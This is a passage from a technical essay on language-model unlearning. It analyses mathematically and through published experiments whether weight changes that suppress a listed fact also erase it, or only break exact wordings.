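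### The edit follows the token into other prompts

The model uses the same row for 1947 after every prompt. If another prompt has the hidden state h′, the edit changes the logit for 1947 by δ · h′. When h and h′ have the same length, this change equals −m times the cosine of the angle between them.

| Cosine with the listed prompt | Fall in the logit of 1947 | Probability of 1947, if it was 0.9 |
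|---|---|---|
| 1 (the listed prompt) | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 3.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

A close paraphrase, whose hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that of the listed sentence, loses nearly as much as the sentence itself. So does any other prompt with a similar hidden state, even one that isn't about Stephen King. A pure output edit therefore ties forgetting more to the token than to the sentence.

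*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives an approximate formula that also covers answers that use a different token, such as the letter A in the multiple-choice item. Training on one token affects another in proportion to the product of two overlaps, one between the hidden states and one between the prediction errors (the differences between the correct tokens and the predicted probabilities). If the model assigns probability to different tokens for the two prompts, the second overlap is close to zero, so training on one barely affects the other even when their hidden states are similar.

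Changing only the output does not explain why a fact would survive in a reworded sentence that ends in the same token. The fact would survive only if the two prompts produced quite different hidden states, or if the change involved more than the output.

The similarity between hidden states for different prompts depends on the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between different prompts of around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), even unrelated questions had cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, so a cosine of 0.9 between two paraphrases is weak evidence that the model represents them as the same question. If different prompts typically had a cosine of 0.8, the edit would lower the score for 1947 by 3.5 after almost any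 prompt.

However, the unembedding uses only the final hidden state, where cosines may be lower. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines above 0.85 halfway through all five model families it examined, but in four of them the average fell sharply over the last two layers. The Llama, Mistral and Pythia figures exclude the last layer.

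Preference training can test whether hidden-state overlap matters in real models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, so, like gradient ascent, it pushes the model away from certain texts. Yet it often makes the preferred response less likely too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived a score for this side effect from the inner products between the two responses' hidden states, summed over all tokens. They then trained models on groups of 512 examples with different scores. Without exception, groups with higher scores lost more probability on the preferred responses. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording of the two responses differs, did not predict the losses, and neither did the overlap of the last hidden states alone.

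Over 99 percent of the inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on one of the datasets, so lowering the probability of one response usually lowers the probability of others. The training also pushed the model towards the preferred response, so the experiment tests the mechanism of transfer but doesn't measure its size under gradient ascent.

### Where the lost probability goes

The one-row edit leaves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that, as the target's probability approaches zero, the runner-up's probability therefore rises to its old value divided by one minus the target's old value. In the earlier toy example, where 1947 had a probability of 86.7 percent and 1948 had 11.7 percent, removing 1947 raises 1948 to 88 percent.

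If the target is a date, replacing it with the runner-up gives a wrong answer, and the model no longer states the fact in response to this prompt. But if the target is "car" and the runner-up is "automobile", the model still gives the same information, even in response to the prompt it was trained on, and has forgotten only a single token.

Gradient ascent shifts even more probability to the runner-up, because it raises that token's logit the most. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that raising the logits of other tokens can make the target improbable even if the target's own logit doesn't fall. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls this concentration of probability on the runner-up a squeezing effect. When the original distribution is very uneven, the less likely alternatives also lose probability.

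The effect also spreads to other prompts. The thesis reports a test on a language model that went through ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO. During DPO, the model's confidence fell quickly even on responses that had never appeared in training. Its confidence rose on strings built from its own top guesses, including those that followed a random prompt.

### A retained prompt can narrow the forgetting

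A retention term forces some output edits to be larger. Suppose 1947 is also the right answer to a retained prompt, such as "India became independent in", and its logit there must stay fixed. Call that prompt's hidden state r. The edit must satisfy both δ · h = −m and δ · r = 0, so only the part of h at right angles to r contributes to δ · h.

Suppose the cosine between h and r is 0.8 and every hidden state has length 20. The usable part of h is then √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as h, so the smallest edit grows by a factor of 1/0.6, from 0.22 to 0.37.

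The effect on a paraphrase depends on how similar the paraphrase is to each of the other two prompts. With a cosine of 0.9 to the listed prompt and 0.9 to the retained one, its logit falls by

4.39 × (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.20.

Without the retained prompt, it fell by 3.95. Protecting that one prompt has made forgetting more specific to the listed sentence's exact wording. If the paraphrase also began at 0.9, its probability now falls to 0.50 instead of 0.15, while the listed sentence still falls to 0.10.

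Retention can also widen forgetting. If the cosine between the paraphrase and the retained prompt is 0.72, the paraphrase falls by 3.95, the same as without retention. If the cosine is 0.6, the paraphrase falls by 5.13, which is more than the listed sentence falls. Retention narrows forgetting only when the paraphrases are similar enough to the retained prompts, which a developer could check before training by comparing hidden states.

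The necessary edit gets much longer as the retained prompt approaches the listed one. At a cosine of 0.95 it is 3.2 times as long as it would be without retention, and at 0.99 it is 7.1 times as long. Enough retained prompts can rule out a one-row edit altogether, because 4,096 independent constraints fix every entry in a row of 4,096. Practical retention terms restrict the edit less, because they penalise changes in probability, not in logits. Lowering the logit of 1947 barely changes the probabilities after prompts where that token was already very unlikely.

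The requirement δ · r = 0 is a simple case of the right-angle condition that Block and colleagues use in their unlearning algorithm. For two-layer networks, they prove that a change to the last layer alone can satisfy the condition, still fit every retained example, and leave at most as many active neurons as there are retained examples. Such a change meets all the constraints on the model's outputs, but, as they point out, the first layer still computes features learned from all the data, including the forget set. To remove those features, they also delete the first-layer weights of every neuron that the new last layer does not use.

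### The cheapest change uses every layer

The one-row calculation assumes that all other weights stay fixed. To drop that assumption, let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to all the weights. For a small weight change Δ, the logit changes by about g · Δ, so the earlier reasoning applies with g in place of h:

Δ = −m g / |g|², with length m / |g|.

Each layer's part of Δ is proportional to its part of g, so a layer's share of the squared weight distance is its squared gradient norm divided by the sum of the squared gradient norms of all layers. The layer contributes the same share of the fall in the logit.

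Take four layers with gradient norms of 3, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the output. The squares add up to 15.

| Layer | Gradient norm | Share | Length of its change | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 3 | 60% | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Next | 2 | 27% | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Next | 1 | 7% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Nearest the input | 1 | 7% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The whole change has a length of 1.13, while changing only the layer nearest the output would require a length of 1.46, or 29 percent more. The smallest change is therefore spread over the network, although most of it is near the output in this example. With 32 equally sensitive layers, each would have a 3 percent share, and the change across all of them would be less than a fifth as long as a change to only one.

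The smallest change is in the output weights only if the logit is much more sensitive to them than to the other weights. The logit's gradient with respect to the unembedding row has norm |h|. For a weight matrix in an earlier layer, at a single text position, the gradient norm is the length of the matrix's input vector times the logit's sensitivity to the matrix's output. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the first norm is larger than the second, so the third premise is a claim about particular models and has to be tested by measurement.

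Earlier layers lower the logit of 1947 by changing the hidden state h instead of the row w. If we could set h directly, the smallest change that lowers this logit by m would point in the opposite direction to w. That change would also lower the logit of every other token whose row resembles w, whereas an edit to w spreads to similar prompts. For example, if the rows for 1947 and 1948 are equally long and have a cosine of 0.7, lowering the logit of 1947 by 4.39 lowers that of 1948 by 3.08, so 1947 loses only 1.32 relative to 1948.

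Razin and colleagues observed this second kind of spread when they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" in answer to a single prompt. The push away from "Never" also lowered the probability of "No", the preferred answer, from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. They attribute such falls partly to the similarity between the two tokens' unembedding rows.

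### A change in every layer can still be local in inputs

When all layers can change, the effect on another prompt depends on the gradient overlap, the cosine between the two prompts' logit gradients. If the gradients have equal norms, the other prompt's logit falls by m times the overlap. An overlap of 0.9 gives a fall of 3.95 and an overlap of 0.2 gives a fall of 0.88, the same as for the one-row edit.

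A change to every layer can therefore leave a paraphrase almost intact if the overlap is small. Forgetting can be limited to the exact wording even when the weight changes aren't concentrated near the output, so the smallest-change argument could be right about the forgetting even if it is wrong about where the weights change.

The overlap combines contributions from all the layers. Suppose both prompts have the gradient norms in the table, and their gradients have a cosine of 0.9 in the layer nearest the output and 0.2 in the three earlier layers. The total overlap is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the paraphrase's logit falls by 2.72. In this example, the lower cosine in the earlier layers makes forgetting narrower than it would be with an edit at the output alone.

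Shared layers can extend an update's effect to the multiple-choice item. The tokens 1947 and A have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so that matrix contributes nothing to the overlap between their logits, but both logits depend on the layers below it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) makes the same point about its own method. Its loss acts directly on the listed token and a few selected rivals, but an update can still move all the other logits through the shared weights.

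These calculations cover one listed prompt, and each additional wording to suppress would add another constraint.

### Other norms give other layer shares

These layer shares are for Euclidean distance, and other norms can give different ones. Under the maximum norm, a layer's share of the squared distance is its share of the weights that move, so four layers of equal size get 25 percent each. Under the L1 norm, the whole change goes into the single most sensitive weight. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that AdamW without its running averages and weight decay takes the steepest direction under the maximum norm.

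Choi and colleagues propose a method that measures the change to each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The size of the whole change is the largest of these norms after adjusting for the matrices' shapes. In the four-layer example, with matrices of the same shape and a single text position, the smallest change by this measure moves every layer by 4.39/7 = 0.63. Its Euclidean length is 1.26, only slightly more than the minimum of 1.13, but each layer now contributes a quarter of the squared length.

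The experiments show that the choice of optimizer affects unlearning results. Llama-3.2-3B was trained to forget 10 percent of TOFU and scored on a scale that combines memorisation, privacy and utility. Gradient ascent with a loss on the retain set scored 0.38 with AdamW, the best spectral variant scored 0.61, and the retrained model scored 0.74. The gains were smaller in most other settings. Since developers mostly use AdamW, the smallest Euclidean change is a poor guide to where their models' weights will change.

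### One token is enough to break a string

Most continuations in a forget set are longer than one token. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one very improbable token makes the string improbable. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the string has a probability of about 0.35. Lowering one of them to 0.001 cuts the string's probability to about 0.0004, even if the other nine stay at 0.9.

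Unlearning can make an exact answer improbable by lowering the probability of a token that doesn't state the fact. Suppose the listed answer is "He was born in 1947" and the model stops predicting "He". The full string becomes improbable, but the model may still predict 1947 as the next token if someone supplies "He was born in". It could also begin its answer with "King" and go on to give the right year.

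Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the listed tokens with the lowest probability, whether or not they matter, because its push on each token is 1 − p, where p is its probability. If one token starts at 0.5 and nine at 0.99, the push is 0.5 on the first and 0.01 on each of the others. Counting only the listed tokens' own rows of the output matrix, and assuming ten different tokens with equally long hidden states, the first token accounts for 99.6 percent of the squared gradient. That token might be the year or an arbitrary choice of phrasing.

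*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) assumes that only a few tokens in a text provide a useful gradient for forgetting, while the rest mostly add noise. Its method gives the useful tokens more weight.

Breaking one token is enough to break an exact continuation, but it is not the smallest change. In the example with ten tokens at 0.9, suppose the hidden states have norm 20 and each token has its own row. Lowering one token to 0.001 then takes an edit of norm 0.46, while lowering all ten to 0.456 makes the string just as improbable with a combined edit of norm 0.38. The smallest edit by Euclidean norm again spreads the change across tokens. Gradient ascent also keeps pushing down the probability of every token in the text, so a year that the model still recalls after the first steps may be lost later in training.

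### Where the linear calculation fails

When the hidden states are fixed, the logit is exactly linear in the unembedding row, so the one-row results hold for edits of any size. The all-layer formula is an approximation because layers act on one another's outputs, so changing two layers together has an effect that neither layer's gradient includes.

The linear formula can be inaccurate for large changes, as a network with two weights, a and b, and output ab shows. Start at a = b = 2, where the output is 4 and the gradient is (2, 2). To bring the output to 0, the linear formula lowers each weight by 1, a change of length 1.41, but this only brings the output to 1. The nearest setting that gives 0 sets one weight to zero and leaves the other alone, a change of length 2. Lowering both weights equally is the smallest change for any fall in output of up to 3. Beyond that, the smallest change lowers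 one weight more than the other. When the output must fall a lot, the smallest change can therefore be concentrated in fewer weights than the linear formula predicts.

The gradients also change during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula for how one training step affects another prompt, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. Even if each step is nearly linear, these errors can add up over hundreds of steps. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against extrapolating from one step of training against a text to the whole run.

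Some evidence suggests that the approximation is reasonable for fine-tuning. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), earlier experiments by Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also treats these influences as changing slowly during fine-tuning, but with less certainty when training substantially alters the hidden states.

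Gradient ascent could be on either side of that line. The 1B model discussed earlier moved by roughly 0.1 percent of the length of its weight vector, which makes the linear formula more likely to apply. The formula probably doesn't apply to the larger models that moved much farther and collapsed. The most direct check would be to compute the gradient overlaps between listed prompts and their paraphrases before unlearning, and see whether they predict how far each paraphrase's logit falls.

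## Does erasing a fact take a larger change?

The fourth premise of the smallest-change argument is that erasing a fact requires a larger change to the weights than only breaking the listed continuations. It cannot require a smaller change, but the difference can be tiny. Experiments on trained models suggest that erasing a fact depends more on which weights change than on how far they move.

### Suppressing several wordings at once

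Suppose we want to lower the answer's logit after K different wordings. Write the gradients of the K logits as the rows of a matrix J, and the required falls as a list m. The smallest weight change that produces all the falls is

Δ = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹m, with length √(mᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹m),

provided that no gradient is a combination of the others. With K = 1, this is the single-prompt formula −mg/|g|². The formula follows from the same right-angle argument as the closest solution in linear regression.

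Every change that suppresses K + 1 wordings also suppresses the first K, so the smallest change for the longer list is at least as large as the smallest change for the shorter one. This holds in any norm and does not require treating the network as linear. It is the rigorous part of the smallest-change argument, but it does not establish how much larger the change must be.

If the gradients of two wordings have the same length and an overlap (cosine) of c, the smallest change that suppresses both wordings is √(2/(1 + c)) times as long as the smallest change that suppresses one. The table continues the earlier example, in which the probability of 1947 had to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Distances are multiples of the smallest change that suppresses the first wording alone.

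| Gradient overlap | Probability after the second wording if only the first is suppressed | Smallest change that suppresses both | Distance needed when pushing only on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.41 | Never enough |

The less that suppressing one wording also suppresses another, the larger the extra change needed to suppress both. At an overlap of 0.9, suppressing the first wording nearly suppresses the second, and fully suppressing both makes the change only 3 percent longer. More generally, a new wording adds to the squared length of the change in proportion to the square of its shortfall, which is how much further its logit has to fall. If the earlier change has already lowered the logit enough, the new wording adds nothing.

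Suppressing two unrelated wordings takes a change only 41 percent longer than suppressing one. Gradient ascent can easily overshoot its threshold by that much, but this doesn't often suppress the second wording, because the direction of the change matters as well as its length. The last column of the table shows how far a run has to go when it pushes only on the first wording. At an overlap of 0.2, it has to go five times as far to suppress the second wording as to suppress the first, although a change 1.29 times as long would suppress both if it pointed in the right direction.

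Suppressing a longer list of wordings can take a much larger change. If every pair of wordings has the same overlap c, suppressing K wordings takes a change √(K/(1 + (K − 1)c)) times as large as suppressing one. For a hundred unrelated wordings, the change is ten times as large. At an overlap of 0.2, it is only 2.19 times as large for a hundred wordings, and never more than 2.24 times as large for any number of them. This is because gradients that all overlap share a common direction, and moving along it lowers every logit at once.

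### How much do different wordings overlap?

The best evidence that gradient overlap matters comes from knowledge editing, in which developers replace one fact in a model with another. A good edit also changes the statements that depend on the fact. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradient for an edited fact with the gradients for related knowledge. The higher the cosine similarity between the gradients, the better the edit spread, across several models, editing methods and measures of success. Overlap was low for negated statements and for other languages, and edits often failed to spread to them. These results are correlational and do not establish that overlap causes the spread.

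Computing and storing full gradients for large models takes a lot of compute and memory. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) therefore compares hidden states from a single layer, the deepest one where the model still represents the fact clearly. For each fact, this requires only part of one forward pass and one stored vector.

Learning shows a similar pattern to forgetting. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a RoBERTa model memorised statements of the form "S was born in O" and was then tested on other versions. It got 32 percent right in question form, but only 3 to 13 percent when the query contained a parenthesis or a distracting word such as "died". Accuracy tended to be lower for versions whose average representation was farther from that of the original statement (correlation −0.68). Transfer was much worse in a model without pretraining, so pretraining evidently creates much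 of the overlap between wordings.

Overlap may depend on sentence structure as much as on topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured gradients on texts that resembled the forgotten ones, in models unlearned by gradient ascent and two other methods. Texts with a similar sentence structure had much higher gradient similarity to the forgotten texts than texts on the same topic did. Unlearning had also raised the loss more on the words of the sentence template than on the keywords. The paper measured these gradients after unlearning, so they may differ from the gradients that guided it.

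Translations can overlap even less. In an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) unlearned a simple English fact and measured the effect in other languages. About half the effect carried over to languages with similar words, such as "ist" or "es" for "is", but little carried over to Russian or Portuguese. An earlier rank-one edit of facts about "cheese" likewise did not carry over to "fromage". The formula predicts that suppressing such distant wordings as well takes a substantially larger change.

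### Why erasing asks for more

Suppressing every wording on a list does not erase the fact, because nobody can list every question that depends on it. For example, a model that stores Stephen King's birth date can use it to answer a question about whether he was alive for the 1969 moon landing.

Suppression also only requires the answer's probability to stay below some limit, whereas erasing requires the answer to stop depending on the fact. A model without the information would give both "yes" and "no" substantial probability when asked whether King was born before 1950. If a model instead gave "yes" a probability of 1 percent, anyone who noticed that it was reliably wrong could recover the fact.

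A model with three weights illustrates how suppressing a fact and erasing it can take changes of different sizes. A look-up weight, a, retrieves the fact. Two read-out weights, r₁ and r₂, turn it into the logit of 1947 after the listed sentence and after a question, respectively. The logits are ar₁ and ar₂, and a logit of zero counts as suppressed.

| Smallest change that achieves this | Look-up weight 2, read-out weights 1 | Look-up weight 1, read-out weights 2 |
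|---|---|---|
| Suppress the sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Suppress both wordings | 1.41 | 1 |
| Remove the look-up | 2 | 1 |

The fourth premise holds when the look-up weight is large. The smallest change that suppresses one wording sets its read-out weight to zero, and suppressing both wordings this way still takes a smaller change than removing the fact. When the look-up weight is small, the premise fails because the smallest change that suppresses even one wording erases the fact. The premise can also fail in the first model if there are more wordings to suppress. Setting five read-out weights to zero would take a change of 2.24, which is larger than the change needed to remove the look-up.

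Suppose training follows the gradient of the sentence's logit until that logit reaches zero. The weights then move by 1.04 in both models. In the first, the look-up weight and the question's logit both fall only from 2 to 1.73, so the fact survives. In the second, both fall to zero. The objective and the distance are the same, but the results are opposite because the starting weights differ. Something similar may explain why the order of earlier training mattered in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

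### A language model forms its answer before reading it out

Real networks seem to compute an answer before their last layers turn it into a prediction, although they have no single look-up weight. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TULIP* by moving hidden states from one model to another. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and another on everything except the 5 percent to be forgotten. They then ran the second model on the forgotten questions, replaced its hidden state at the current position with the first model's state from the same layer, and let it finish the computation.

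The second model predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens correctly on its own. It received the earlier part of each answer, so it could guess many tokens from grammar and context. With the transplanted states, it predicted all of them correctly. Its later layers had never been trained on the facts, so the missing information must have come from the transplanted states.

A transplant just before the unembedding would almost certainly succeed, because little computation would remain. A more informative test is to find the earliest layer from which every later transplant also works. Kim and colleagues found that this layer varied widely between inputs. They concluded that unlearning should disrupt the layers that form the answer and leave alone the layers that read it out, which the model also needs for everything else.

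The paper's unlearning method, TULIP, looks for this boundary separately for each answer token. It applies the model's unembedding to the hidden state at each layer and takes the boundary to be the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction. It then trains the hidden state at that layer to be orthogonal to the token's unembedding row. The gradient reaches only the layers up to the boundary, and a retention term keeps hidden states on the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

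Kim and colleagues measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with those of the retrained model. A value near 1 means the test detected little difference. TULIP scored 0.89 on the original questions and 0.81 on paraphrases, while NPO, the bounded alternative to gradient ascent, scored 0.24 and 0.06. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.00 on both, so this test cannot show whether its forgetting weakened when the questions were reworded.

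In one example, the original model was asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi and answered "Hina Ameen". After NPO, the model wrote "HinaAmeen" without the space, which breaks the exact string but keeps the fact. After TULIP, it gave the same wrong name as the retrained model.

TULIP's results support half of the fourth premise. They suggest that forgetting carries over to paraphrases only if the layers that form the answer change, but they don't show that the change has to be large. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the update was too localised to survive rounding. If they are right, TULIP made forgetting carry over well to paraphrases with a fairly delicate change.

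Choosing the right layers is not enough by itself either. When Kim and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain loss at the layers TULIP had chosen, utility rose from 0.80 to 0.94, but forget quality only from 0.000000004 to 0.0001. These figures come from a single run.

In another of their tests, forgetting from gradient ascent did transfer to a new format. They unlearned raw documents about cybersecurity from the 7-billion-weight Zephyr model and then asked it separately written multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent with retention reduced accuracy from 0.427 to 0.277 and TULIP reduced it to 0.267, both close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Gradient ascent reduced general knowledge somewhat more than TULIP did. On biology, accuracy was 0.498 after gradient ascent and 0.370 after TULIP, a larger difference than on cybersecurity. Forgetting a whole field involves many documents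 with varied wording, so their gradients may share a direction that the gradient of a single sentence would not reveal.

### When two features share a direction

Erasing a fact may damage other knowledge represented by the same directions in the hidden states. Avoiding that damage takes a larger change, or may be impossible. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input had 16 features, most of them usually absent, which the network compressed into four hidden numbers. In one set of 30 networks, two of the features, A and B, were represented by exactly opposite directions.

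Samanta and colleagues compared two ways of making the networks stop outputting B. Removing B's direction from the hidden numbers raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training B's output to stay small left the error on A unchanged. The design guaranteed the second result, because the encoder, which produced the hidden numbers, was fixed and each output had its own weights.

The suppressed networks still contained information about B. In a larger set of 100 networks with the same geometry, each score measured how well the networks could tell inputs with B apart from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, B's output bias, raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815.

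They also prove that if the cosine between two directions is ρ, a linear map that removes one exactly and preserves the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). If the cosine is 1 or −1, no such map exists. Retaining a prompt lengthened the edit to one row of the unembedding by the same factor, 1/√(1 − ρ²). Erasing a fact that shares its direction with retained knowledge may therefore take a much larger change than hiding it.

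When the encoder could train too, the result went against the smallest-change argument. Training nearly erased B from the hidden numbers, although hiding it would have been enough to satisfy the penalty on B's output. The length of B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.200 to 0.002, and restoring the output bias no longer helped.

In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues traced the cause to training the other 15 outputs. They took networks that already suppressed B, unlocked the encoder and trained only those outputs. B's contribution shrank from 0.200 to 0.0025. It stayed at exactly 0.200 when they repeated the training with B absent from every input, and fell only to 0.176 when they trained B's output alone. B was unrelated to the other features, so it acted as noise in the shared hidden numbers, and shrinking it let the network reconstruct the others better.

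Language-model unlearning usually resembles the version with B absent. A retain set leaves out the facts to be forgotten, so hidden features specific to those facts may rarely be active on it. The retention loss would then do little to shrink those features. Unlike B, which predicted nothing, facts in a language model help predict related facts. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

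The training also didn't delete B completely. Decision trees trained on the hidden numbers could still detect B, scoring 0.72 on the same scale, down from 0.93, although a linear classifier was close to guessing. With a little noise added to the hidden numbers, the trees' score also fell to about 0.5.

### A one-layer edit that reaches paraphrases

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed facts by altering one matrix in one layer, and the changes usually held when the facts were worded differently. The fourth premise would therefore be false if it meant that changing a fact requires changing many layers.

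They first looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer, and then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Late states at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected. So did middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name, mostly because of the feed-forward parts there.

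Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a feed-forward matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key k represents the subject, and the new value v makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text. The correction has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. If C were the identity matrix, this would be the smallest Euclidean change that turns k into v, just like the one-row edit of the unembedding. With the real C, the formula minimises the disturbance to other keys instead.

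In a small example, the matrix has a single row, the key is (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output for this key has to fall by 1. The smallest change is (−0.5, −0.5), with length 0.71, while the ROME formula gives (−0.2, −0.8), with length 0.82. The ROME edit is 17 percent longer but causes 36 percent less total squared change in other outputs, so a good edit is not necessarily the shortest one.

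The edit also works on paraphrases because the model forms the key before it processes most of the wording. These models process text from left to right, so in a prompt that begins with "Stephen King", the hidden states at "King" are the same whatever comes next. Meng and colleagues also averaged the key over 50 short random introductions so that it would depend less on the preceding words.

They tested 7,500 invented facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The paraphrase score is the percentage of reworded prompts after which the new answer was more likely than the old one. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects after which the old answer, still correct for them, remained more likely.

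| Method | Paraphrase score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on each weight's change | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The fine-tuning results fit the smallest-change argument well. Limiting how far each weight could move left the success rate on the original prompts at 99 percent but almost halved the paraphrase score. Without the limit, the edit spread to paraphrases but also to unrelated subjects. ROME avoided this trade-off with a rank-one edit to a single matrix, which changed the weights in a better-chosen direction. Such an edit can still have a large Euclidean length, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit of small Euclidean length can generalise.

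ROME replaces one fact with another, which is easier to specify than the absence of a fact. Each edit also works in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's famous landmark, and changing that takes a second edit. Erasing a fact that can be recalled in both directions therefore adds at least two constraints.

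Later editing methods have worked well for unlearning in some settings. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), two of these methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, beat every unlearning baseline on a combined score for forgetting and retention when the knowledge came from pretraining. When it came from fine-tuning, WISE beat only two of the baselines and AlphaEdit only one.

### Fact look-up against output components

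A more direct comparison trains different parts of the same model to forget the same facts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the layers that look up the sport, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the hidden states after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they selected the feed-forward parts of those layers.

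They compared these layers with components chosen by output tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the final answer. One version is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to find important hidden states. Another is attribution patching, a faster approximation that mostly selected late feed-forward layers. Guo and colleagues then trained the models to forget every basketball player's sport, using a loss whose gradient shrinks once the right answer is improbable. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

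| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact look-up layers | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 |

Training the components closest to the output suppressed the answer to the original prompt but left multiple-choice performance largely intact, as the smallest-change argument predicts. However, when the whole model was trained, unlearning transferred almost as well as when only the look-up layers were trained. The optimiser changed other components even though it could have changed only the output ones.

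The task may have made transfer unusually easy. Every forgotten answer was "basketball", so unlearning each listed fact pushed the model in the same direction. With four sports to choose from, random guessing would score 0.25, and the two best scores are below that. Those models had apparently learned to avoid "basketball" rather than lost all information about who played it.

A second task avoided this problem by changing the sport the model associated with 16 or 64 individual athletes. Only edits to the look-up layers transferred meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 percent in how often the model chose the new sport. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the forgotten information returned after edits to output-traced components,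 compared with about 20 percent after edits to the look-up layers.

Their closest test of the fourth premise measured the size of the change by counting weights. They trained a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, with a penalty on the number removed. On the basketball task, masks on output-traced components needed to remove far fewer weights than masks on the look-up layers to bring accuracy on the original prompt to zero. Only the masks on the look-up layers transferred to multiple choice. By this count, breaking the exact prompt took a smaller change than removing the fact.

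However, zeroing one large weight can move the model farther than zeroing many small ones, so a count of zeroed weights doesn't measure Euclidean distance. On a broader set of facts, Guo and colleagues found that masks on the look-up layers again did best on multiple choice, but there were no significant differences on paraphrases.

### Larger, or only elsewhere?

Some measurements of how far the weights move suggest that erasing does take a larger change. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop producing toxic text. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by their hidden states, while the language model learns to make those states indistinguishable. REPO moved the weights substantially farther than NPO or DPO, which target only output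 probabilities, and it resisted attempts to retrain the toxicity.

However, Sepahvand and colleagues used learning rates 2 to 10 times as high for REPO as for NPO, and higher rates generally move weights farther. REPO also suppressed toxicity more, scoring 0.096 on GPT-2 Small against 0.139 for NPO, so some of the extra distance may have produced the extra suppression. A fair comparison would have both methods make the listed texts equally improbable.

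Other measurements don't show the same pattern. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, RMU, which scrambles hidden states, moved Llama-3.2-1B by 0.77, about as far as NPO (0.75) and slightly less far than gradient ascent. So acting on hidden states does not by itself require a larger change. RMU's forgetting was also easy to reverse, so its short distance is not evidence that a small change can erase facts.

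Their test of cybersecurity knowledge in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 separates distance from lasting forgetting more clearly. The original model scored 0.583.

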